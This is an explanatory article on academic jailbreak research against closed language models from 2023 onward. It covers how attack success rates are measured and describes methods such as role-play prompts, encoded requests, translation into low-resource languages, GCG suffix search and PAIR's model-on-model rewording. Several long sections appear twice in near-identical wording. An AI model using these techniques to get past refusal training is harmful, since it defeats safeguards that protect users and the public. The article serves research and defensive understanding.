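# Academic jailbreak papers against closed language models, 2023 to 2026

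## What a jailbreak paper is and why universities could write so many

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from early iPhone owners, who jailbroke their phones to install software that Apple did not allow. People began applying it to language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users started posting screenshots of answers the chatbot was supposed to withhold. University researchers began publishing papers on jailbreaks in 2023. Many of those papers targeted closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a chat window or an API, a connection that lets their own programs send it text and receive its replies. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all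 closed.

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, some of which is about fraud, weapons and break-ins. Developers deal with this largely by training the model further, once it can write, to decline the kinds of request they forbid. This refusal training leaves most of the knowledge in place. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, describes the result as a model that still has hazardous knowledge, with refusal added as a security feature.

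*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example. Someone asks a chatbot which tools would cut down a stop sign, and the chatbot declines because that would be vandalism. The person then sends a jailbreak, here the same question written in a different form, and the chatbot lists the tools.

To count such cases, Wei and colleagues labeled each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer to the original question, or unclear. Instructions for a bath bomb in reply to a question about a bomb count as unclear. The researchers did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy or quality, because they were studying how refusal fails. Their count can therefore include empty jailbreaks, which are responses that do not refuse but contain nothing useful for the harmful request.

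### How the papers keep score

An attack can only be judged against a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The attacker in *Jailbroken* is close to an ordinary user. They can type anything into the chat and react to the replies, but they cannot see the weights or the training data, edit the standing instructions that precede the conversation, or alter earlier messages. This is a black-box attack, which uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker also has the weights and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place grey-box access between the two. It gives partial information, such as the probabilities behind each word.

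Someone without access to GPT-4's weights can develop an attack prompt on a model whose weights anyone can download, then send that prompt to GPT-4. If the prompt also works on GPT-4, the attack has transferred.

The main result in a jailbreak paper is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. If a researcher tries 50 requests and the model answers 30, the ASR is 60%. A "judge" decides whether a response counts as an answer, and it may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model.

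The rate also depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries an attack gets for each request. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, write this into the definition. For $n$ requests and a budget of $B$ tries,

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le b\le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b})$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $y_{i,b}$ is the model's reply on try $b$, and the judge $G$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one success in $B$ tries is enough for the request to count. This matters a lot. Suppose each try has a one-in-ten chance of working, independently of the others. With a budget of one the expected ASR is 10%; with a budget of ten it is about 65%, and neither the attack nor the model has changed.

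So an ASR depends on the whole experimental set-up. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of attacks, defences and benchmarks, treats every result as a combination of the model, the attack, any defence in place, the sample of requests and the judge.

### The standard paper

A typical jailbreak paper fills in those slots and reports the results in a table. A good example is *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, which Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. The details here are from the revision.

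Their list held 100 forbidden requests in ten categories, such as physical harm and disinformation. They used a second language model as the attacker. The attacker reworded the request, received the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and revised the wording if the attempt failed. They ran 30 such conversations of up to three rounds for each request, or at most 90 tries. They tested the method on two models with downloadable weights and five closed ones.

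They wanted an automatic judge, so they had three experts label 100 responses and compared six candidates with the experts' majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed most often, at 88%. Llama Guard, a downloadable model from Meta, agreed on only 76%, but they chose it because it rarely mistook a harmless response for a successful jailbreak and because other researchers could rerun it. That caution also made it miss 47% of the responses the experts had counted as jailbreaks.

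| Target model | Weights | ASR | Average tries per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | open | 88% | 10.0 |
| Llama-2 | open | 4% | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 48% | 23.7 |
| Claude-1 | closed | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | closed | 0% | – |
| Gemini | closed | 73% | 23.5 |

With 100 requests, each percentage point is one request, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by three requests, and Claude-1's average comes from three successes. The differences between developers are much larger and more interesting.

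For comparison, Chao and colleagues also tested an earlier white-box attack, which they could run directly only on the two open models, and ten popular templates from a public website where hobbyists collected jailbreaks. They also tried prompts that had worked on Vicuna against other models, and 52% worked on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and none on Claude-2.

After one jailbreak paper, a researcher can write another by keeping the requests, target models and judge and swapping in a new method, or by testing the same method on new models as they come out. By 2024 researchers were arguing over how many of these variations deserved a paper.

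### Why the work suited universities

Jailbreak research needed very little equipment. Chao and colleagues ran all their experiments through public APIs, and their method jailbroke Vicuna in 34 seconds on average, for less than three cents. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared test set with a leaderboard, offered a testing pipeline that runs entirely on cloud models, so groups without their own graphics processors could use it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that tries many variants of each request. For less than $50 per model, it achieved an ASR of over 85% on GPT-4o-Mini and 66% on GPT-4o, two of OpenAI's closed models. For the cheaper target models, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

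Attacks are also written in plain language, so a student can understand the basic experiment in an afternoon. Most machine-learning security research takes longer to understand.

Bucknall and Trager (2023) report in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that a PhD student told them experiments through the API get expensive once they need statistical significance, unless OpenAI supplies credits. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten academic access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026 and found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers provide credits. Credits pay for more use of a model but do not in themselves give access to its internals. He and colleagues point out that repeated attacks from an ordinary account run into rate limits and abuse detection, and may get the account suspended.

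Each new model gave researchers another target. When a developer releases a model, the attacks already published have not been tested on it, and nobody outside the company needs permission to test them. In 2026, for example, He and colleagues could run the method that Chao and colleagues had published in 2023 against models that did not exist when it was published.

Universities also wrote so many jailbreak papers because outsiders lacked the access that some other research needs. Casper and colleagues set out which techniques each level of access allows. With queries alone, a researcher can run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on other models, and search automatically for better wordings. Almost all jailbreaking can be done this way. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, needs the weights and the internal activity they produce. Fine-tuning,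 which means training the model further, needs its own form of access.

To study how this shaped research, Bucknall and Trager coded 66 AI safety papers by the kind of access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers. Company researchers mostly studied models their own employers had built (26 of 37 papers). Of the 18 papers from academics, ten used openly available models, five used an API, two mixed approaches and one used a model built by the researchers' own employer. None of the 25 interpretability papers or 19 papers on alignment (making a model behave as its users intend) relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 15 papers that evaluated model behavior.

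Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access could determine whether a project happened. One described a lab that "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another interviewee said there were still easy findings to be made by testing how models behave from inputs and outputs alone.

I would put real weight on this evidence, but it stops short of proof.

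## What a jailbreak paper is and why universities could write so many

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from the early iPhone, whose owners jailbroke their phones to install software that Apple did not allow. People began using it for language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users posted screenshots of answers that the chatbot was supposed to withhold. From 2023, university researchers published papers on jailbreaks. Many of those papers targeted closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a chat window or an API, which lets their own programs send it text and receive its replies. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all closed.

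A language model learns from a huge amount of text, some of it about fraud, weapons and break-ins. Developers deal with this largely through refusal training, in which a model that can already write is trained further to decline the kinds of request they forbid, though it mostly keeps the knowledge. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, describes the model as starting out with hazardous knowledge and the ability to use it, with refusal added as a security feature.

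*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example. Someone asks a chatbot which tools would cut down a stop sign, and the chatbot declines because that would be vandalism. The person then sends a jailbreak, which is the same question rewritten in a different form, and the chatbot lists the tools.

Wei and colleagues labeled each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer to the original question, or unclear. For example, if a model was asked about a bomb and gave instructions for a bath bomb, the result was unclear. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy or quality, because they were studying how refusal fails. Their count of on-topic answers could therefore include empty jailbreaks, which are responses that do not refuse but contain nothing useful for the harmful request.

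### How the papers keep score

An attack can only be judged against a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The attacker in *Jailbroken* is close to an ordinary user. They can type anything into the chat and react to the replies, but they cannot see the weights or the training data, edit the standing instructions that precede the conversation, or alter earlier messages. This is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker also has the weights, and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate level, grey-box access, which gives partial information such as the probabilities behind each word.

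Someone without access to GPT-4's weights can still develop an attack on a model whose weights anyone can download, then send the resulting prompt to GPT-4. If the prompt also works there, the attack is said to have transferred.

The main figure in a jailbreak paper is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of requests. If a researcher tries 50 forbidden requests and gets an answer to 30, the ASR is 60%. Researchers use the term "judge" for whatever determines what counts as an answer. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model.

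The rate also depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries an attack gets for each request. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, write this into the definition. For $n$ requests and a budget of $B$ tries,

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le b\le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b})$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $y_{i,b}$ is the model's reply on try $b$, and the judge $G$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one success in $B$ tries is enough for the request to count. This matters a lot. Suppose each try has a one-in-ten chance of working, independently of the others. With a budget of one the expected ASR is 10%; with a budget of ten it is about 65%, and neither the attack nor the model has changed.

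An attack success rate (ASR) describes a whole experimental set-up. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of attacks, defences and benchmarks, treats every result as a combination of the model, the attack, any defence in place, the sample of requests and the judge.

### The standard paper

The usual jailbreak paper fills in those slots and includes a table. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2023), is a good example of the form. They posted the paper in October 2023 and revised it in July 2024; the details here are from the revision.

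Their list held 100 forbidden requests in ten categories, such as physical harm and disinformation. They used a second language model as the attacker. The attacker proposed a rewording of the request, received the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and revised the rewording if it had failed. They ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds for each request, or at most 90 tries. The targets were two models with downloadable weights and five closed ones.

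They wanted an automatic judge, so they had three experts label 100 responses and compared six candidates with the majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%. They chose Llama Guard, a downloadable model from Meta, although it agreed on only 76%, because it rarely classified a harmless response as a successful jailbreak and because other researchers could rerun it. This strictness also meant that it missed 47% of the responses the experts had counted as jailbreaks.

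| Target model | Weights | ASR | Average tries per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | open | 88% | 10.0 |
| Llama-2 | open | 4% | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 48% | 23.7 |
| Claude-1 | closed | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | closed | 0% | – |
| Gemini | closed | 73% | 23.5 |

With 100 requests, one percentage point is one request, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are three requests apart, and the average for Claude-1 comes from three successes. The gaps between developers are much larger.

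For comparison, Chao and colleagues also tested an earlier white-box attack, which they could run directly only on the two open models, and ten popular jailbreak templates from a public website. When they tried prompts that had worked on Vicuna on other models, 52% worked on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and none on Claude-2.

A researcher can easily get a second paper from the first by keeping the requests, the targets and the judge and swapping in a new method, or by keeping the method and waiting for new targets. People later disagreed about how many of these variations deserved a paper.

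### Why the work suited universities

The experiments needed very little equipment. Chao and colleagues ran all of theirs through public APIs, and against Vicuna their method found a jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, for less than three cents. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared test set with a leaderboard, offered a testing pipeline that runs entirely on cloud models, so groups without their own graphics processors could use it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that tries many variants of each request. It reached an ASR of over 85% on GPT-4o-Mini and 66% on GPT-4o, two of OpenAI's closed models, for less than $50 per model. On the cheaper targets, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

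An attacker also did not need much training. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) point out in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* that anyone who can write a sentence can try to fool a chatbot, whereas fooling an image classifier had taken considerable technical skill.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a PhD student says that experiments through the API get expensive once they need statistical significance, unless OpenAI supplies credits. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026 and found that both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering credits to outside researchers. Credits pay for more use of a model but do not in themselves give access to its internals. He and colleagues note that repeated attacks from an ordinary account also run into rate limits and abuse detection,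 and may get the account suspended.

Each new model gave researchers another target, because no published attack had been tested on it and outsiders did not need the developer's permission to try. For example, Chao and colleagues published a method in 2023 that He and colleagues could run in 2026 against models that did not exist in 2023.

Universities also wrote so many jailbreak papers because outsiders could not do some other kinds of research on closed models. Casper and colleagues set out which techniques each level of access allows. Queries alone are enough for much of jailbreaking, since a researcher can use them to run test sets, write attacks by hand, test whether attacks developed on other models transfer, and search automatically for better wordings. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, requires access to the weights and the internal activity they produce.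 Fine-tuning, or training the model further, requires its own form of access.

Bucknall and Trager studied how access to models shaped research by interviewing 12 researchers and coding 66 AI safety papers by the kind of access each had used. Company researchers studied models built by their own employers in 26 of 37 papers. Of the 18 papers from academics, ten used openly available models, five used an API, two mixed approaches and only one used a model built in-house. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated what models do relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 interpretability papers or the 19 on alignment (making a model behave as its users intend) did.

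Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide whether a project happened. One described a lab that "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another said there were still easy results to find by testing how models behave from inputs and outputs alone.

This is good evidence that access steered academic research, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks in particular. Bucknall and Trager gathered their papers in April 2023, before most of the jailbreak literature existed. They filed adversarial attacks under robustness, a category of seven papers, and found that robustness researchers often wanted fine-tuning and word probabilities as well. Academics who wanted to look inside a model could download one, but interviewees complained that the best downloadable models of 2023 were much weaker than the leading ones. Researchers who wanted to publish on the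 leading models could study little except their behaviour, and jailbreak attempts gave them behaviour they could score roughly as pass or fail.

The restriction outlasted the first wave of papers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators still often get black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to do their work. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) similarly argues that the text closed models return supports limited and noisy evaluation, while open weights are enough for many interpretability questions.

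The access that made these papers easy to write also limited what researchers could explain. Casper and colleagues observe that an outsider cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it, so a refusal might come from either. Bucknall and Trager mention a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular kind of training and learned after publication that the model had never received it.

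### Hobbyists, companies and governments

Other people attacked these models before academics did, and some were better equipped. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people from the early online scene in December 2022 and January 2023. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, several universities and a cannabis farm. They did it out of curiosity, for fun and out of some concern about harm, and people in the scene posted much of what they found directly to Twitter and Reddit. A screenshot shows only that a jailbreak worked once, on one request, whereas the papers measured how often jailbreaks worked across many requests. When Chao and colleagues ran the ten website templates over their 100 requests, the average ASR was 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4.

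Developers also test their own models by deliberately trying to make them fail, which they call red teaming. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe internal teams and invited outsiders, including academic groups, so the same professor may both red-team for a company and write independent jailbreak papers. In red teaming, the company picks the testers and the version of the model, which may be an unreleased one without its safeguards. It also decides how much to disclose in the system card, its report on testing at release. University researchers writing their own papers typically test the version available to the public and choose their own question.

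Government testers have had some of the deepest access to closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as examples, but notes that such access remains at the developer's discretion. These testers also look for universal jailbreaks, which Davies, a researcher at the UK institute, distinguishes in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* from a model saying something toxic once. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most forbidden requests and can carry a user through a long harmful process. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also exempted the testers from account bans, an exemption that a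 university team on an ordinary account does not have.

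## 2023: the papers that started the surge

At the start of 2023 the published evidence suggested that refusal training worked and was improving. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had compared four kinds of model at three sizes. Only the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to train a model, became harder to attack as they got larger. In March, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests. OpenAI had asked people to try to get around the model's refusals and had trained it on the results, but conceded that this did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks. In May, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 resisted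 hand-written jailbreaks better than GPT-3.5 in every scenario tested, although 45% of attempts to get harmful content out of GPT-4 still succeeded.

Five papers first posted between July and October 2023 made it much harder to believe that jailbreaks would fade as models got bigger and developers trained them harder. That expectation had been reasonable in the spring, because people wrote the known jailbreaks by hand and a developer could train against each one as it turned up.

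### The prompts that users shared

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied hand-written jailbreaks. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mostly on labels that users had attached.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Nearly four in five shared only one jailbreak, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Some people on Discord asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

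To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues grouped similar ones and took five from each of 11 major groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and sent each combination five times to each of six models, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. Three of the models were closed (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2) and three were open (ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna). They used ChatGLM, one of the six targets, to judge the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 90% of a sample of 400.

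The average attack success rate was 69% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt got over 99% on each. These averages overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, and GPT-4 answered 44%. Many of the questions were about topics like inheritance tax or investing a pension, which OpenAI's policy restricted but its models usually answered questions about anyway. On political lobbying, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the plain questions and 90% of the jailbroken ones, because some of the prompts told the model to play a character with no interest in the subject.

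The category of illegal activity is a better test. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the plain questions in that category, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. So the model had learned to refuse these questions when someone asked them directly, but refused them far less often when they arrived inside a long set of instructions. Separate filters helped little. Shen and colleagues tested three of them on GPT-3.5, one at a time, and the best lowered the average ASR by nine percentage points.

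### Two explanations of why refusal fails

Jailbreaks already had plenty of attention online and in the press by July 2023, when Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why they work.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse forbidden requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can create a conflict in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable given the text so far. The model may then answer, because most of its training favours answering.

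The second is mismatched generalization. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous variety of text. Refusal training uses much less data and covers fewer kinds of input. The model therefore understands some kinds of input that its refusal training didn't cover, and it may follow a forbidden request written in one of them.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks. They tested 30 methods, including a few popular ones from a jailbreak website, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main list had 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so both companies had already had a chance to train their models against them. The researchers judged every response by hand, partly because many were garbled or encoded.

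The methods included controls for two attacks based on competing objectives. Each control changed only the part of the attack meant to create the conflict. On GPT-4, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. These are differences of five and eight requests, so the exact sizes mean little, but both are in the direction expected if competing objectives explain why the attacks work.

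The best evidence for mismatched generalization came from requests written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 mostly could not read them. It gave an unclear response to 91% and answered 3%. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered 34%. The more capable model was vulnerable here because it was more capable, which is not what the earlier results on size would have led anyone to expect. (Role-play attacks went the other way, and worked better on GPT-3.5.)

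Combinations of simple attacks did best. One had a success rate of 94% on GPT-4, and another had 84% on Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Wei and colleagues then ran the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

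The results for Claude also showed that training a model against one kind of jailbreak does little to protect it from others. Claude resisted every role-play attack, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. It even refused a harmless question when it was placed inside one of these role-plays, but other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues argued from this that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. They pointed to the training method that OpenAI had published for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. This method rewards the model for answers that people prefer, but also penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. That trade-off is part of the training objective, so a bigger model trained in the same way still has it. Mismatched generalization may even get worse, since refusal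 training has to cover each new ability. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot read an encoding will miss a forbidden request written in it.

The controls are good evidence that the two mechanisms exist, but weaker evidence that they explain jailbreaks in general. The categories are also broad enough that a jailbreak can usually be made to fit one of them after the fact. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the details of their models private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis, but notes that researchers do not understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*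 (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization, from experiments that combine attacks a model can withstand individually.

### A program that finds jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues devised most of their attacks by hand. Researchers had been trying to automate that work, with little success. For about a decade they had known how to fool image classifiers with automatically calculated changes too small for a person to see. Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. They have to replace it with a different word, and there are a huge number of possible replacements.

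In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that existing automatic attacks had limited success against chat models with refusal training. This could mean either that the models were robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers proposed running the attacks on test cases where a working input was known to exist, so that a failure would show the attack was weak.

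The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published a much stronger attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The method, usually called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the weights of open models to search for text that makes a model likely to comply when someone attaches it to a forbidden request.

Zou and colleagues ran the search on 25 requests, using two sizes of Vicuna and in one case two further open models. They then tried the results on 388 requests that had played no part in the search. They counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which sometimes came down to human judgment. The same text worked on many different requests, and it often transferred to closed models:

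| Closed model | Request alone | Best single short text | Any of four texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attack had up to four tries per request. Success against PaLM 2 was measured even more leniently, because the researchers checked eight responses each time and counted a success if any complied. The paper also reports GPT-4's figure inconsistently, as 53.6% in one place and 46.9% in another.

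"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" showed that the search for jailbreak strings could be automated. A developer can train a model to refuse a particular string, but anyone with an open model and a good graphics processor can run the search again and find another. Zou and colleagues thought refusal training had mostly prepared models for the tricks people try, whereas the paper's method, GCG, produced strings that no person would think of writing.

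Zou and colleagues suggested that text built on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making it a rough copy. That would explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5 and the very low one on Claude 2, but not the results on Claude 1 or PaLM 2. The researchers suspected that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses even if neither learned from the other's answers.

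Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed the word "universal" in the title. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tested transfer among 13 open models and found that a string that works on one model may well fail on another. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran directly on them, while models that had only learned to imitate good answers were easy to jailbreak. The researchers did not test closed models, so their results do not contradict the table above.

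*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced the strings' effect to a shallow mechanism in which the added text dominates the information the model uses just before it starts to reply. Strings that did this more strongly worked on more requests. Interfering with the mechanism at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of the model's usefulness.

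### One model attacks another

GCG had practical drawbacks. It needed the weights of at least one model, and in a comparison by Chao and colleagues, it used about 256,000 queries per request and nearly two hours on a high-end GPU. Its output also looked like gibberish, which made it easy to spot.

In October 2023 Chao and colleagues published PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one language model rewords requests to another. The "twenty queries" in their title matches an experiment on 50 requests from Zou and colleagues' list, where PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 62% of the requests and needed about 17 tries for each success. Their main experiment, which used other requests and a different attacking model, had a lower success rate of 48%.

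PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, one of the simplest defences, did little to stop them. With the filter in place, GCG's ASR on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-4, PAIR's fell from 48% to 40%. Chao and colleagues built the prompts against models without the filter, so these were not adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knew about the filter might have done better.

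The back-and-forth between PAIR's two models mattered less than one might expect. PAIR was most likely to find a jailbreak on its first or second try within a conversation, and further rounds helped less and less, so the researchers chose many short conversations over a few long ones. Much of PAIR's strength seems to come from making many fresh attempts cheaply.

Role-play was the most successful of the three approaches given to PAIR's attacking model, and on its own it found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks of Vicuna. Hobbyists had been using role-play on ChatGPT by hand since its first weeks. PAIR automated this, but it did not reveal a new weakness as Wei and colleagues had. The attacking model did not need to be very good. Vicuna jailbroke another copy of itself on 78% of requests, more than GPT-3.5 did in the same role, possibly because GPT-3.5's refusal training interfered.

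### Languages that refusal training missed

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), also released in October, described a simple attack that used a public translation service to translate forbidden requests into languages with little available text, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English.

They tested 520 requests in 12 languages, divided into three groups of four by how much text exists in each language. Human annotators sorted the replies into the same three categories that Wei and colleagues used. In English, GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests. If an attacker could try all four languages in a group and needed only one to work, the ASR was 11% for the languages with the most text, 22% for the middle group and 79% for those with the least.

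The 79% success rate allows four tries per request. Zulu, the most successful single language, reached 53%, about the same as the 56% that the most popular template on a jailbreak website reached on the same requests. Many attempts failed without a refusal. About two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. Successful replies tended to be less detailed than those from the English template.

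The comparison between the groups is fair because each got four tries, and the gap is very large. Yong and colleagues interpreted it as mismatched generalization, meaning that GPT-4 had learned enough of these languages to follow a request, but its refusal training had not carried over to them. It is probably the clearest example found that year, because the attack changes only the language of the request. Two other research groups reported similar findings around the same time.

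Yong and colleagues showed that the attack worked but could not explain why, because they did not know which languages OpenAI had used in training or at which stage. They were more certain about the consequences. The roughly 1.2 billion people who speak languages with little available text were using a model with weaker safeguards. Everyone else could get the same weaker safeguards by paying two cents per thousand characters for translation. Developers who tested their models mainly in English would not have noticed the weakness.

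### Rates that belong to 2023

The findings in these papers do not depend much on the exact percentages. Half as large a gap between English and Zulu would still have been worth knowing about, and so would an encoding that only the better model could read. GCG mattered because earlier programs had mostly failed to find any jailbreaks.

The percentages themselves are difficult to use. All five papers attacked something called GPT-4:

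| Paper | Version of GPT-4 | Requests | Judge | What the rate counts | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | before July 2023 | 317 | the researchers | any of three attacks | 96% |
| Zou and colleagues | March 2023 | 388 | partly human judgment | any of four texts | 47% |
| Shen and colleagues | March 2023 | 390 | ChatGLM | average of 55 prompts | 69% |
| Yong and colleagues | June 2023 | 520 | human annotators | any of four languages | 79% |
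| Chao and colleagues | January 2024 | 100 | Llama Guard | up to 90 tries | 48% |

The rates in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks, because nearly everything else in the table changes from row to row. The choice of judge alone could change a rate substantially, and researchers have since re-graded attacks like these more strictly. When Chao and colleagues compared judges, one based on a list of refusal phrases from Zou and colleagues' work wrongly counted 23% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks.

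The model version also matters. When Chao and colleagues reused GCG texts that had worked on Vicuna, 57% succeeded on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on the newer GPT-4.

Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 to measure how their effectiveness changed over time. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version, where the best prompt's ASR had fallen from nearly 100% to 48%. GPT-3.5 still answered the questions without jailbreak prompts about as often as before, so OpenAI had not made it stricter in general. But the November version refused to add one and one when the request included a prompt that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts. When they slightly reworded the best ones, the ASR rose again to as much as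 86%.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern when they compared 17 attacks on nine models in *JailbreakRadar*. Attacks built on rules of thumb could reach high success rates, but defences stopped them easily.

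## 2024: common benchmarks and successes that turned out to be empty

Many early jailbreak papers graded each response with a yes or no, often by checking only whether the model had refused. This was quick because refusals are easy to recognise. But an attacker wants a usable answer, and a model can fail to give one without refusing. From February 2024, researchers measured how often models did this, and it was often enough to change which attacks looked best.

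### Searching for an apology

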